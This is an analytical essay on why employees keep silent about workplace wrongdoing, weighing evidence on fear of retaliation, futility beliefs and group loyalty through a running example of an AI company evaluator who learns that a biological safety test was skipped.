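Detert and Edmondson did four studies. They began with interviews in a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to test whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs as these employees, and whether those beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors explained. They did, for all five beliefs listed in *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), a reader's summary of the paper.

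All five would affect the evaluator:

- She presumes that her manager identifies with the launch process, so that he will hear criticism of it as criticism of him.
- She thinks she needs solid data or a solution before she speaks. The law asks only for reasonable cause to believe, but her own rule asks for proof.
- "Don't bypass the boss" rules out the attorney general, and probably the company's own board.
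- "Don't embarrass the boss" rules out the launch meeting, where an objection might still stop the launch.
- She takes it for granted that speaking up harms a career.

Only the last of these is plainly a fear of retaliation. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that voice can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Better protection may not change the mind of someone who feels this way, because she isn't weighing it against the likely punishment. Glassenberg (2012) writes in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* that employees absorb these beliefs from dealing with authority over time, so the evaluator may have learned hers from a teacher.

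The survey results warrant a little caution. People who have kept quiet have a reason to agree afterwards that employees shouldn't embarrass the boss, because it makes their silence look like good manners. A survey would show a link between the belief and the silence whether the belief came before the silence or after it.

### How often reporters say they suffered retaliation

Across 42 countries in 2022 and early 2023, a median of 46% of employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation for it, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI). The figure includes anyone who perceived retaliation after at least one of their reports, so it is not the risk of retaliation for a single report. If each report carried a 20% chance of retaliation, someone who made three would have a 49% chance of being counted.

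ECI's American figures go back further, and they look alarming:

| Survey year | Rate as ECI published it in 2021 | Rate as ECI published it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 13% | – |
| 2009 | 15% | – |
| 2011 | 21% | – |
| 2013 | 22% | – |
| 2017 | 44% | – |
| 2020 | 79% | 66% |
| 2023 | – | 49% |

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) reported that retaliation had "skyrocketed", but according to a footnote in the same document, ECI had changed the answers people could choose. Until 2017 they could answer yes or no. In 2020 they could answer "Yes, after every report", "Yes, after some of the reports" or "No, I never experienced retaliation", and ECI added the two kinds of yes together. An employee who had made four reports and faced retaliation for one might have answered no to the old question, but could choose "Yes, after some of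 the reports" in the new version.

The new answers probably don't explain the whole rise, because the rate had already doubled between 2013 and 2017, when people still chose between yes and no. ECI's chief executive, Patricia Harned, suggested in an interview for *Retaliation Against Whistleblowers Is on the Rise* (Kronk, 2021) that employees had become more aware of what counts as retaliation and so were more likely to say yes. An ECI researcher made the same point in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Spotlight on ECI Research*, adding that people now objected to behavior they would have accepted five years earlier. If they are right, part of the rise comes from a change in what people call retaliation.

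ECI has also revised the 2020 rate, from 79% to 66% in 2024. The global median for 2020 was first published as 61%, but Jaeger, reporting on the 2023 results, gives it as 46%. A likely reason is that ECI had begun basing the rates on people who had seen anything on a list of specific types of misconduct, rather than people who said yes to a general question about it. The general question tends to pick out those who saw something serious, and they may well face more retaliation. The 13% and 79% figures therefore should not be treated as a trend.

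Perceived retaliation was steadier in the Merit Systems Protection Board's federal surveys. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of the reporters who believed they had been identified as the source perceived threats or acts of reprisal. That is lower than ECI's recent rates, even though it includes threats. The lack of change suggests that nearly two decades of legal protection did not make retaliation much rarer.

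All these rates depend on what reporters believe about other people's motives. A reporter who gets a dull assignment can't know whether she would have got it anyway, and she is likely to suspect retaliation. The 2020 results suggest that some people answer loosely. In the United States, reporters described theft of their belongings as often as a poor performance review (19% each), and that much theft in offices seems unlikely. But the surveys also miss real retaliation. A reporter never hears about the phone call that lost her a job, and ECI's surveys, like the federal ones, miss many of the people who lost their jobs for reporting.

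### How rarely legal claims succeed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and it was supposed to give corporate whistleblowers the strongest protection anywhere. Its rule on causation is as favorable to employees as California's. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) collected every decision from the law's first three years, more than 700, and coded the reasons for each. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints first, ruled on 361 and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative judges ruled on 93 appeals, and employees won six (6.5%).

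Most of these employees lost because of how officials read the statute, not because their managers had hidden the retaliation too well. About two thirds of those who lost at OSHA, and 95% of those who lost before a judge, failed on a legal requirement before anyone decided whether retaliation had occurred. A third of those who lost before judges did so because they had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, or had reported fraud in general when the judge required securities fraud. When judges did decide causation, employees won 55.6% of the time, but with six wins in total, that can only mean five cases out of nine, which is too few to prove much.

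Short filing deadlines hurt people who suffer slow retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative says retaliation typically begins within three weeks of a report but often continues for a year or longer. An employee who waits to see whether things will improve may miss the deadline.

Congress and the courts have since removed some of these obstacles. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the law to employees of a listed company's private contractors, as the National Law Review reported. Employees have not become more successful before the agency. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, OSHA closed 803 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found merit in nine. If we exclude settlements, withdrawals and cases that moved to federal court, as Moberly did, employees won nine of 475, or 1.9%.

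Settlements change the picture, however. OSHA records a "merit" decision only when it sides with the employee and the two parties could not come to terms, so a strong complaint that ends in a deal never counts as a win. The figures for all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, in fiscal year 2023, show how much this matters:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | 23 | 0.6% |
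| Settled | 868 | 24% |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 59% |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 15% |
| Moved to federal court | 42 | 1% |

About a quarter of these employees got a settlement or a ruling in their favor. The share was slightly lower in 2007, at 19% to 21%, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. It found that nearly all of the successes were settlements. A lawyer advising an employee on her chances should give her both numbers, because she is very unlikely to win a ruling but has a realistic chance of a settlement. The statistics count all settlements alike, whether they are worth a great deal or very little.

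Low success rates also don't show how many employees deserved to win. Corporate defense lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that employees lose at the Labor Department because their complaints are weak. Some surely are, but OSHA's totals can't show how many. The totals are even less informative about employees who were ostracized and never filed a complaint, the group this view is mostly about.

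### Groups that suffer more retaliation also report more

In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys, groups that suffer more retaliation also report misconduct more often, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of retaliation kept people silent. In the 2020 survey, 95% of American top managers who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 64% of employees who weren't managers. Among those who reported, 92% of the top managers and 45% of the non-managers said they suffered retaliation. Of the ten countries surveyed, India had the highest rates of both reporting and retaliation, and Russia had the lowest. In 2023, Americans who worked on the road reported far more often than office staff and suffered far more retaliation.

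Changes over time support the same conclusion. Between 2020 and 2023, the American retaliation rate fell from 66% to 49%, as the Ethics & Compliance Initiative now calculates it. The reporting rate also fell, even though employees should have felt safer.

This comparison doesn't refute the view, because more reporting may lead to more retaliation. People who make more reports have more chances to be punished for one of them. A low retaliation rate may mean that fear keeps people quiet, which leaves nobody to punish. Some respondents may also say yes to most questions, which would raise both the reporting and retaliation rates. But the comparison does rule out using a high retaliation rate as evidence of why people stay silent, because these rates describe people who spoke.

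Asking silent employees for their reasons is more direct, but the answers depend on which employees are asked. In a Gallup survey, 20% of employees who had not reported unethical behavior they knew of firsthand said they had been afraid of retaliation. Among people who said they would not report misconduct, 59% cited this fear, according to 2025 figures from the ethics company Ethisphere, as reported by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees. The surveys differ in several ways, but the most important is probably that one asked about past silence and the other about a hypothetical situation. People who imagine reporting think first of what might happen to them, while people who have let something pass remember that they were busy, unsure, or thought someone else would deal with it. Those who kept quiet out of fear may also prefer to give another reason, so 20% could be too low.

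Many employees who report wrongdoing suffer no retaliation. They make up slightly more than half of reporters by ECI's global figure, and they were about two thirds of identified federal reporters. Few people hear about them. The best-known whistleblowers are those who lost their careers or made the cover of *Time*, like Sherron Watkins of Enron.

### Why rare punishments can still silence people

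A defender of the view can reply that the true rate of retaliation matters little, because employees act on what they believe. Suppose ten people in a department of 50 have reported something over the years. Managers dealt with nine of the reports quietly and kept the reporters' names confidential, but the tenth reporter was a popular engineer, and her manager drove her out. Her colleagues know only about her case. They would be wrong to conclude that people who report usually lose their jobs, since only one in ten did, but they would be reasoning sensibly from what they had seen.

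Some of the employees interviewed in 2003 had learned to fear speaking up from what happened to colleagues. A woman in advertising said she had "seen people's throats torn out" for complaining about broken promises. An employee in finance kept quiet because a colleague had raised the same issue and got a harsh answer. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people more easily recall what confirms their fear, so they may exaggerate the danger even when they know of cases that ended well.

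This reply is convincing as psychology, but it weakens the original argument about the law, which was that employees correctly believe courts can't protect them from informal retaliation. If employees are reacting to a few vivid stories, or to rules they learned at school, the law's weakness is not what keeps them quiet, and they might not notice better remedies. Making retaliation rarer would help only slowly, unless employees also heard about reports that ended well. The explanation is also very hard to test with data on punishment, because the fear it describes doesn't depend on how often people are punished.

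The fear is still enough to keep people quiet, and there is good evidence that many employees have it. It remains unclear how many would report wrongdoing without it.

### Anonymous channels and small teams

If retaliation can't be proved or repaired, an anonymous channel can prevent it by keeping managers from learning whom to punish. It works equally well against dismissal and shunning, and it doesn't require the employee to trust a court. California's requirement that large AI developers provide such a channel is therefore better suited to preventing informal retaliation than anything else in the state's AI law.

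Many employees don't trust the channels for reporting wrongdoing. In 2020, 32% of American non-managers told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) that they did not trust a report to remain anonymous. Older ECI figures offer some support for their distrust. Among people who reported first to their supervisor, 17% said they suffered retaliation, compared with 40% of those who went first to a hotline. The difference doesn't show that hotlines are dangerous, because some callers give their names, and people tend to call when the problem is serious or the supervisor is the culprit. Still, 40% is far too high for a channel meant to keep people safe.

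A report can identify its author without naming her. Suppose an evaluator reports that a biological test never took place, which a dozen people know. To be taken seriously, she quotes an entry from the test log, which only five of them can open. She is one of two people in that group who asked about the test before the launch. Her manager therefore has an even chance of guessing who wrote the report before any investigation begins.

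The details that make a report useful are often ones that only a few people could know. If she left out the log entry, all twelve would be under suspicion, but an investigator would have much less information. If he then asked which test was missing, any precise answer would narrow the list of suspects again.

Her manager can also act on a guess. A court would require proof that he knew she had reported, but he can leave someone out of a meeting without it. If he can't decide between the two suspects, he can exclude both, and the one who said nothing will suffer too. So in a small team, anonymity protects fairly well against dismissal, because a company that fires someone on a hunch takes a legal risk, but rather poorly against the informal punishments that, on this view, employees fear most.

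Anonymity works much better when many people could have seen the same thing. A warehouse worker who reports blocked fire exits is one of hundreds who walk past them every day. An outside agency can also hide its source by asking for every test record from the past year instead of only the missing one. That would help the evaluator unless she had already raised the matter with her manager, as most companies ask employees to do first.

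## The view that employees expect a report to change nothing

Suppose the evaluator's company had a channel through which she could report the skipped test with no risk of being identified. She might still not use it, because the model is already on the market, the managers who skipped the test would decide whether to run it now, and she has never heard of a report that changed a launch. She holds a futility belief, the expectation that a report will not lead to correction, which people can hold without being afraid of anyone.

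### Why even a small cost is too much

Researchers who study speaking up mostly think it depends on whether employees believe that speaking will make a difference and that it is safe. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of a 2014 review by Elizabeth Morrison, puts both judgments at the center of the decision. A ban on retaliation addresses only the question of safety.

Legal protection may not be enough to make an employee report, as a rough formula shows. Let *p* be the chance that a report leads to correction, *B* the value the employee puts on correction, and *C* the burden of reporting. If she cares only about results, she will report when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. She bears *C* whether or not the report succeeds. Even with full legal protection, *C* includes evenings spent writing the report, interviews with investigators, and months of working beside people she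 has accused. When *p* is close to zero, this burden is enough to keep her quiet.

In the 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, 54% of federal employees said a belief that nothing would be done would affect, to at least some extent, whether they reported wrongdoing. Fewer, 37%, said the same of a fear of being suspended, demoted or fired.

The formula also implies that futility should matter less when more is at stake. If *B* is fifty lives, a 5% chance of success justifies a lot of trouble. In the 2010 survey, 97% of federal employees said that a danger to people's lives would be important in encouraging them to report, and 90% said the same of knowing that something would be done. So the view probably explains silence about waste better than silence about a dangerous product. The formula also omits the shame of staying silent, which would lead some people to report a danger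 they expected nobody to fix.

### Two failed reports and a hidden success

An employee can reasonably come to believe that reporting is futile. Suppose that when the evaluator joined her company, she thought it equally likely to be responsive, correcting 80% of reported problems, or unresponsive, correcting 10%. She would then have estimated a 45% chance that any given report would succeed.

In an employee's first year, a colleague reports a data leak and nothing changes. If reports fail 90% of the time at an unresponsive company and 20% of the time at a responsive one, a failure is 4.5 times as likely at the unresponsive company, so she lowers her estimate of the chance that hers is responsive. The next spring she sees another report fail.

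| What she has seen | Chance that the company is responsive | Chance that a report succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| One failure | 18% | 23% |
| Two failures | 5% | 13% |
| Two failures, then a success | 28% | 30% |
| One failure and one success | 64% | 55% |

If correction is worth 100 points to her and the harm to her from reporting is 20 points, she will report if the chance of success is above 20%. Time, worry and strained friendships account for 15 of those 20 points, and the risk of dismissal accounts for 5. She would still have reported after the first failure, but not after the second. If the law removed the risk of dismissal completely, she would report at any chance above 15%, but at 13% she would still say nothing. With slightly different numbers, the law would lead her to report. Protection from punishment matters to people who are already close to reporting,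 and the two failures have made her less willing to report.

Suppose that the second report had worked. The company disciplined a manager and changed a procedure, but it told nobody because personnel matters are confidential. If she had known, her estimate would have been 55% instead of 13%. She mistakenly counted silence as failure. At a company that never announces outcomes, she would hear nothing whether a report succeeded or failed, so hearing nothing should not have changed her estimate. Few people are likely to reason that carefully about a colleague's complaint.

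After two failures, one visible success would raise her estimate to 30%, and she would report again. But if her colleagues have watched the same failures and drawn the same conclusion, nobody will file a report that could provide that success.

### How the silence sustains itself

The loop begins when a manager ignores a report, or deals with it and tells nobody. The employee who made the report cannot tell which happened. She mentions it to a few colleagues, who then think it less likely that a report of their own would change anything. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned agencies that employees judge management by how it treats their peers, and that those who see a colleague dismissed may decide not to bother reporting what they have seen themselves. A later article, *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, lists the routine failure to act on or answer suggestions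 among the practices that researchers most often link to silence.

When employees expect a report to change nothing, fewer of them report, and those who still do may be different people. Huang (2023), in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, expects that when an organization does not act on what employees tell it, those who wanted to help the organization will fall silent, while those with a grievance or an interest of their own will turn to open conflict. This is a theory and not a finding. If it is right, a growing share of the remaining reports will look like personal quarrels, and a manager who dismisses them will feel justified by experience.

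When employees file fewer reports, managers take the silence as good news, as Morrison and Milliken argued. They see no reason to hire another investigator or to answer faster. Colleagues then see the next person who reports something wait even longer for a reply.

### Acquiescent silence

An employee who has watched reports change nothing for years may stop weighing costs and benefits. Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, called this resigned silence acquiescence and used quiescence for silence that is tense and fearful. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary of their chapter, a quiescent employee knows that things could be different, is often angry, and needs little encouragement to speak, whereas an acquiescent employee has accepted the situation as normal and is hardly aware of alternatives. Whiteside and Barclay (2012), in *Echoes of Silence*, compare acquiescence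 to learned helplessness, Martin Seligman's term for what he saw in animals given shocks they could not escape. Many later did not try to escape even when they could.

Pinder and Harlos thought that acquiescent employees must stop seeing their circumstances as inevitable and become dissatisfied again before they can speak. They argued that this takes a large public event, whereas a small change can be enough to make a frightened employee speak. They gave the example of the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts of assault and harassment led many other victims to come forward. Until then, each victim could believe that anyone who complained belonged to a deviant minority. They used the case only as an illustration, and the chapter contains no data.

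If this view is right, a company that opens a new hotline will hear mainly from people who were already close to reporting. If the evaluator has given up on changing anything, she may walk past the hotline poster every day without connecting it to the skipped test.

### Three studies of powerlessness

People with little power at work have good reason to think that a report from them would change little. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See describe three studies they conducted with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of health care workers, and a survey of employees in many industries. They concluded that people who feel they have little power relative to others at work are more likely to withhold what they know. The effect was significantly weaker among employees who considered their supervisor open to input. Their summary does not give the size of these effects.

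The surveys alone could not show whether employees felt powerless before they began keeping quiet, since years of silence may also make people feel powerless. The experiment helps with this problem, although a laboratory can reproduce only a mild version of being junior at work.

The studies fit both this view and the one about fear, and both probably contribute to silence. Morrison thinks a low sense of power makes people less confident that speaking up will make a difference, a feeling she called "why bother?" in remarks reposted in NYU Stern's *Profs Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See's research on employee silence*. But powerless employees are also easier to punish. An open supervisor should reduce both worries, because they are more likely to act on a report and less likely to resent it.

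### Why managers fail to respond

Some managers ignore reports because they committed the wrongdoing themselves, as the evaluator's manager did. Others know something the employee doesn't, such as an exception that a lawyer approved, but forget to explain it.

Managers' insecurity may be a more common reason. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) proposed that managers who doubt their own ability avoid suggestions from staff because these threaten their self-image. In a study of 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company, managers with less confidence in their abilities asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less (summarized in Fradera, 2014). Fast and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they led some participants to doubt their competence as managers. These participants became more defensive and, as a result, asked for less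 input, judged an employee who spoke up more harshly, and were less willing to act on the employee's suggestion.

Both studies were about suggestions for improvement. A report of wrongdoing is a stronger criticism, so an insecure manager might well react worse to it, but Fast and colleagues did not test this. Their results suggest that the managers who most need to hear about problems tend to discourage people from raising them.

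A manager may also believe a report but not pass it on because he expects his own superiors to do nothing. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare*, a study of managers in municipal services during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that 32% were silent out of resignation, and 37% out of fear, more often than occasionally. An employee who tells such a manager about a danger has done what most companies ask of her, but the information goes no higher. She will probably conclude that the organization knew and did nothing, even though the people who could have acted never heard about the danger.

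### Is futility a cover for fear?

Employees who kept quiet out of fear may tell researchers that reporting would not have helped, because that is more respectable than admitting they were scared. They may also come to believe it. If so, surveys overstate how often people stay silent because they expect reporting to change nothing, and better protection would increase reporting more than the surveys suggest.

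Milliken and colleagues quote a man whose case shows how hard it can be to separate fear from a sense of futility. When he raised a concern about some policies at work, someone told him to shut up and called him a troublemaker. He could not risk his job, so he went into what he called "a detached mode" and became a "yes man". A survey taken a year later might record only that he had given up, and not the threat that led him to do so.

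Different things affect the two motives, however, which suggests that one is not just a polite name for the other. Whiteside and Barclay asked Canadian business students to imagine working for a company that treated its staff either fairly or unfairly. One group of 91 imagined having an idea for a better storage system. Another group of 152 imagined knowing of serious safety violations in a meat-processing plant that could cause illness or death. The students rated how much each of several reasons for silence would affect their decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent).

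| Situation | Reason for silence | Fair company | Unfair company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage idea | Futility | 2.24 | 3.13 |
| Storage idea | Fear | 2.77 | 3.14 |
| Unsafe meat plant | Futility | 1.72 | 2.58 |
| Unsafe meat plant | Fear | 2.96 | 3.38 |

Unfair treatment raised futility beliefs by more than one standard deviation in both experiments, which is a large effect. It raised fear by less than half a standard deviation, and in the storage experiment that increase was not quite statistically significant. A company's conduct therefore seems to change futility beliefs more easily than fear.

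In the meat plant, however, fear was a stronger reason than futility, even at the unfair company. This result counts against any claim that futility is the main barrier when the wrongdoing is serious. The students were also willing to say they would be afraid, which counts against the idea that people cite futility to hide their fear. But they were about 20 and had nothing to lose, so real employees might answer differently.

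Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's later work describes similar evidence from a survey of 33 countries. Resigned silence, but not fear-based silence, was more common in countries with high power distance, where people more readily accept large differences in power.

### How often reports lead to correction

Whether employees are wrong to expect a report to change nothing depends on how often reports lead to change, and good figures on this are scarce. The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2011 report gives detailed figures on whom employees told and how those employees were treated afterwards, but none on whether the problems they reported were corrected.

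How often employers act on reports would be hard to measure. A company that investigates a report and correctly finds nothing wrong has not ignored it, but the reporter may feel that it has. Reporters also never learn about many of the corrections their employers make. Surveys of reporters would probably underestimate the rate, and surveys of employers would probably overestimate it.

The Board asked 32 offices of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, how much employees' disclosures helped them, and 24 replied. In most of their comments, the offices described the disclosures as very important, and in many they said that disclosures had led to successful prosecutions and saved money. One office wrote that its agency's most significant work of the past year had started with an anonymous whistleblower. Inspectors general depend on tips and have a reason to encourage them,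 but prosecutions are a matter of record, so some reports clearly do succeed.

Few reports go to these offices, though. In 2010 only 5% of federal employees who had observed wrongdoing told an inspector general, while 33% told their immediate supervisor. At least 70% of all respondents thought an inspector general would take their allegations seriously, so distrust does not explain this well. They may have doubted that an inspector general's attention would fix the problem, and people who have seen wrongdoing may be more cynical than their colleagues. Still, many employees seem to have kept quiet even though they knew of an office where they expected to be taken seriously.

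A survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators found that those who speak up about potentially harmful behavior by colleagues report better patient safety than those who don't. *Cultures of silence among health professionals harm patients, study finds*, from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, presents this as evidence that silence harms patients. Silence may do so, but people also speak up more readily in hospitals that already listen to them, and those hospitals are likely to be safer for other reasons.

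### Telling people what happened

If employees stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, employers should answer reports quickly and tell employees the outcome. The Merit Systems Protection Board recommended this even for reports that turn out to be wrong. A manager who finds no wrongdoing should tell the employee that he took her report seriously, explain how he reached his conclusion, and encourage her to come forward again. When privacy rules or a criminal case prevents him from giving details, he can still tell her that someone acted on it.

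The best evidence that a manager's response affects later reporting comes from studies of ordinary suggestions. *When and why does voice sustain or stop* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in the United States and a survey that questioned employees in China twice. Employees who had spoken up were more likely to do so again if their leader behaved humbly, and less likely if the leader was abusive. But humility is not the same as feedback, since a manager can listen humbly and then do nothing. None of this research tested whether telling some reporters the outcome and withholding it from others affected the number of later reports. A large company could test this by introducing outcome notices in half of its offices first.

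Merely asking employees for their concerns is a weaker remedy. *When Inviting Voice Backfires* argues that its effect depends on how dominant the leader seems to employees, so an executive known for suppressing opposition may gain little by inviting them to speak freely.

Feedback can also confirm employees' belief that reporting changes nothing. If the evaluator's company really corrects only 10% of reported problems, its staff will learn from honest outcome notices that reporting is nearly pointless. So a company has to fix problems before it can gain much from publicizing the fixes.

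The monthly updates required by California's AI law are among its few protections that directly address the belief that reporting is futile. But they go only to the person who reported, and the belief reinforces itself through colleagues who saw the report made and heard nothing more. Those colleagues would need some account of the outcome too.

In a small team, announcing what a report changed could expose the reporter. If the company reran the biological test and said that an employee's report had prompted it, everyone would see that reporting works, but her manager would also know that one of about a dozen people had reported him. A yearly summary that mixed her case with many others would hide her better, but her colleagues might wait months to find out that anything had changed.

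## The view that loyalty to the group keeps people quiet

An employee who could report safely, and who expected her report to work, might still say nothing because reporting would feel like a betrayal. For example, her manager might also be her friend. Even if she could report him with complete anonymity to a regulator that was certain to act, she would know that he had lost his job because of her. A ban on retaliation does not remove this reason for silence, since the harm she wants to avoid would fall on him.

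Making reports more effective could make this problem worse. The rough formula for futility is that an employee reports when *p* × *B*, the chance of correction times its value to her, is greater than *C*, the burden of reporting. If correction would end a friend's career, a loss she values at *L*, she reports only when *p* × (*B* − *L*) is greater than *C*. Suppose *B* is 100 points and *C* is 15. If no friend's career is at risk, she needs a 15% chance of success. If a friend's career is at risk and is worth 60 points to her, she needs about 38%. If it is worth 90, she would not report even if success were certain.

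### Essays on fairness and loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that a person who catches a friend doing wrong has to choose between fairness, which means treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which means favoring one's own. They tested this in five online studies with 83 to 157 participants each.

In the first study, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, such as whether they would rather have a fair friend or a loyal one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who preferred fairness were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28).

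Waytz and colleagues then tried to shift people's values to see whether their answers changed. They had 142 people write short essays on why being just is more important than being loyal, or the reverse, and asked how willing they would be to report the same seven offenses. They repeated the experiment with 151 people, who were told that the essays were part of a separate study. The table gives the average willingness to report in both experiments.

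| Culprit | First: fairness essay | First: loyalty essay | Second: fairness essay | Second: loyalty essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.17 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 3.45 |

The essays made the most difference for family and almost none for strangers, as one would expect if loyalty was holding people back. Most coworkers probably fall between an acquaintance and a close friend, where the gap was 0.3 to 0.7 points.

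No group wrote about a neutral topic, however, so the fairness essays may have made people more willing to report, or the loyalty essays may have made people less willing. Only the second effect would show that loyalty keeps people quiet. People who had just argued in writing that justice matters more than loyalty may also have felt they had to give answers that matched their essays.

Another experiment came closer to real behavior because participants believed their answers could deprive someone of work. Waytz and colleagues asked 157 online workers to write about the importance of fairness or of loyalty among their fellow workers, then showed them a badly done typing task, supposedly by the previous participant. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that this person had broken the rules and to recommend barring them from future studies (4.36 against 3.72). But participants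 risked nothing themselves, and the person they judged was a stranger.

The remaining study gives a rough idea of how common the motive is. Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to recall a time when they had either reported or not reported wrongdoing by someone they knew. Coders found fairness among the reasons in 44 of the 61 stories about reporting, and loyalty in 36 of the 74 stories about keeping quiet, or about half. Many of these stories involved friends and relatives, though, and matters such as infidelity. People may also prefer to remember themselves as loyal rather than scared.

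### Moral concerns among federal employees

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), the same three researchers, Dungan, Young and Waytz, looked for these motives in a real workforce, using the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees. Among employees who had seen wrongdoing, they compared 1,764 who told someone with authority with 1,312 who said they did not report it. They grouped dozens of survey questions into 14 factors and estimated how each was related to reporting, holding the other 13 constant.

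The table shows how much the odds of reporting changed with each additional point on a factor's scale, for the factors most relevant here. If 60 of 100 people report, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Concern for others, such as valuing public service | +32% |
| Understanding what the agencies that receive reports do | +16% |
| Seeing one's own organization as fair | +13% |
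| Fear of reprisal | 0% |
| Loyalty | −12% |
| Wanting anonymity and protection before reporting | −15% |
| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | −17% |

Concern for others was related to reporting more strongly than any organizational factor. An employee with a 40% chance of reporting at the lowest score for concern would have an estimated 67% chance at the highest. The link between loyalty and reporting was much weaker. An employee with a 60% chance at the lowest loyalty score would have about a 51% chance at the highest. Even this may overstate the link, which was no longer statistically significant once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred.

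Loyalty looked far more important in survey answers about what people would do. It was the strongest of the 14 factors, and it counted most against reporting a supervisor or coworker and least against reporting a contractor. A second study, of 150 workers in various industries, also found a strong effect, but again only on hypothetical reports. Yet when Dungan and colleagues asked those workers what would decide whether a colleague reported wrongdoing, the workers ranked loyalty eleventh of the 14 factors and fear of reprisal near the top. Surveys about why others stay silent may therefore overstate the role of fear.

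Some of what the loyalty score measures is probably fear of informal retaliation, so the table does not show that fear is harmless. The score averages five worries: getting someone in trouble, harming the organization's reputation, setting off other investigations, damaging relationships with coworkers, and being seen as disloyal. Only the first two are clearly about other people's interests. The last two resemble the fears of a bad label and damaged relationships that Milliken and her colleagues heard about in interviews. The fear score mostly covers worries about promotions, awards and appraisals. People who scored high on loyalty also tended to score high on fear (a correlation of 0.67).

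The survey also asked about values after the fact. Someone who reported a colleague last spring may since have decided that loyalty is overrated.

### Wrongdoers inside and outside the team

If loyalty keeps people quiet, it should do so mainly when the wrongdoer belongs to their group. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, tested this with the same federal survey by comparing employees according to how strongly they agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit.

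When the wrongdoer belonged to the unit, 61% of observers in the least cohesive units reported it, compared with 48% in the most cohesive. When the wrongdoer was an outsider, 42% reported it in the least cohesive units and 59% in the most cohesive. The effect of a close team on reporting therefore depends on who the wrongdoer is. Close teams seem to protect their own members and to support anyone who reports an outsider.

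People in hostile teams may report each other out of spite, which would raise the 61%. Fear could also explain part of the drop, because a close team can make life harder for a member who reports another. Bergemann and Aven repeated the analysis with only the reporters whose names had stayed secret, and found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the reports themselves had damaged relations in the team. But it doesn't rule out fear, because the people who kept quiet may have expected to be found out if they reported.

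Bergemann and Aven found similar results in an experiment. They asked 294 working adults to imagine that they were on either a close or a divided team and had learned of wrongdoing by a teammate or an outsider. Those who imagined a close team were less willing to report a teammate, and more willing to report an outsider, than those who imagined a divided one.

Loyalty can keep people silent even where an institution tries hard to prevent this. Bergemann and Aven cite a study of midshipmen at the U.S. Naval Academy in which 30% did not report honor code violations they had witnessed, out of loyalty to their peers.

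### Loyalty as a reason to stay and complain

The economist Albert Hirschman thought loyalty helps organizations learn about their problems. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two responses to an organization's decline, which are to leave (exit) or to try to change it (voice). In a later essay of the same title, he explained that he had considered leaving generally easy unless a person feels loyal, whereas voice usually takes time and effort. People who feel nothing for an organization will therefore tend to leave. Loyalty "holds exit at bay" (quoted in Lowenstein, 2025), which keeps the people who care about a problem in a position to complain about it.

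Loyal employees' decision to stay matters because, as Lowenstein notes, someone who leaves can't complain later, while someone who has complained can still leave. This is less true of whistleblowing than of ordinary complaints, since a former employee can go to a regulator. But she no longer sees new evidence or attends the meeting where someone might change the decision.

Hirschman's argument is more convincing about why loyal employees stay than about why they would speak up, since they can also stay and wait. Zhang, who reviewed the book, writes that loyalty in Hirschman's sense means believing that "the right turns will more than balance the wrong ones" over time. An employee who believes this has a good reason to overlook a single wrong turn.

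The federal survey contains a small hint that Hirschman was partly right. The concern-for-others score, the factor most closely tied to reporting, includes the statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". People who agreed with it tended to agree with statements about serving the public. So devotion to an organization and reluctance to get a coworker into trouble may have opposite effects on reporting, even though both are called loyalty.

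### Why identification can lead to wrongdoing or dissent

Organizational identification is the degree to which people see belonging to an organization as part of who they are. An employee who identifies strongly with her company feels its successes and embarrassments as her own, even if she dislikes many of her coworkers.

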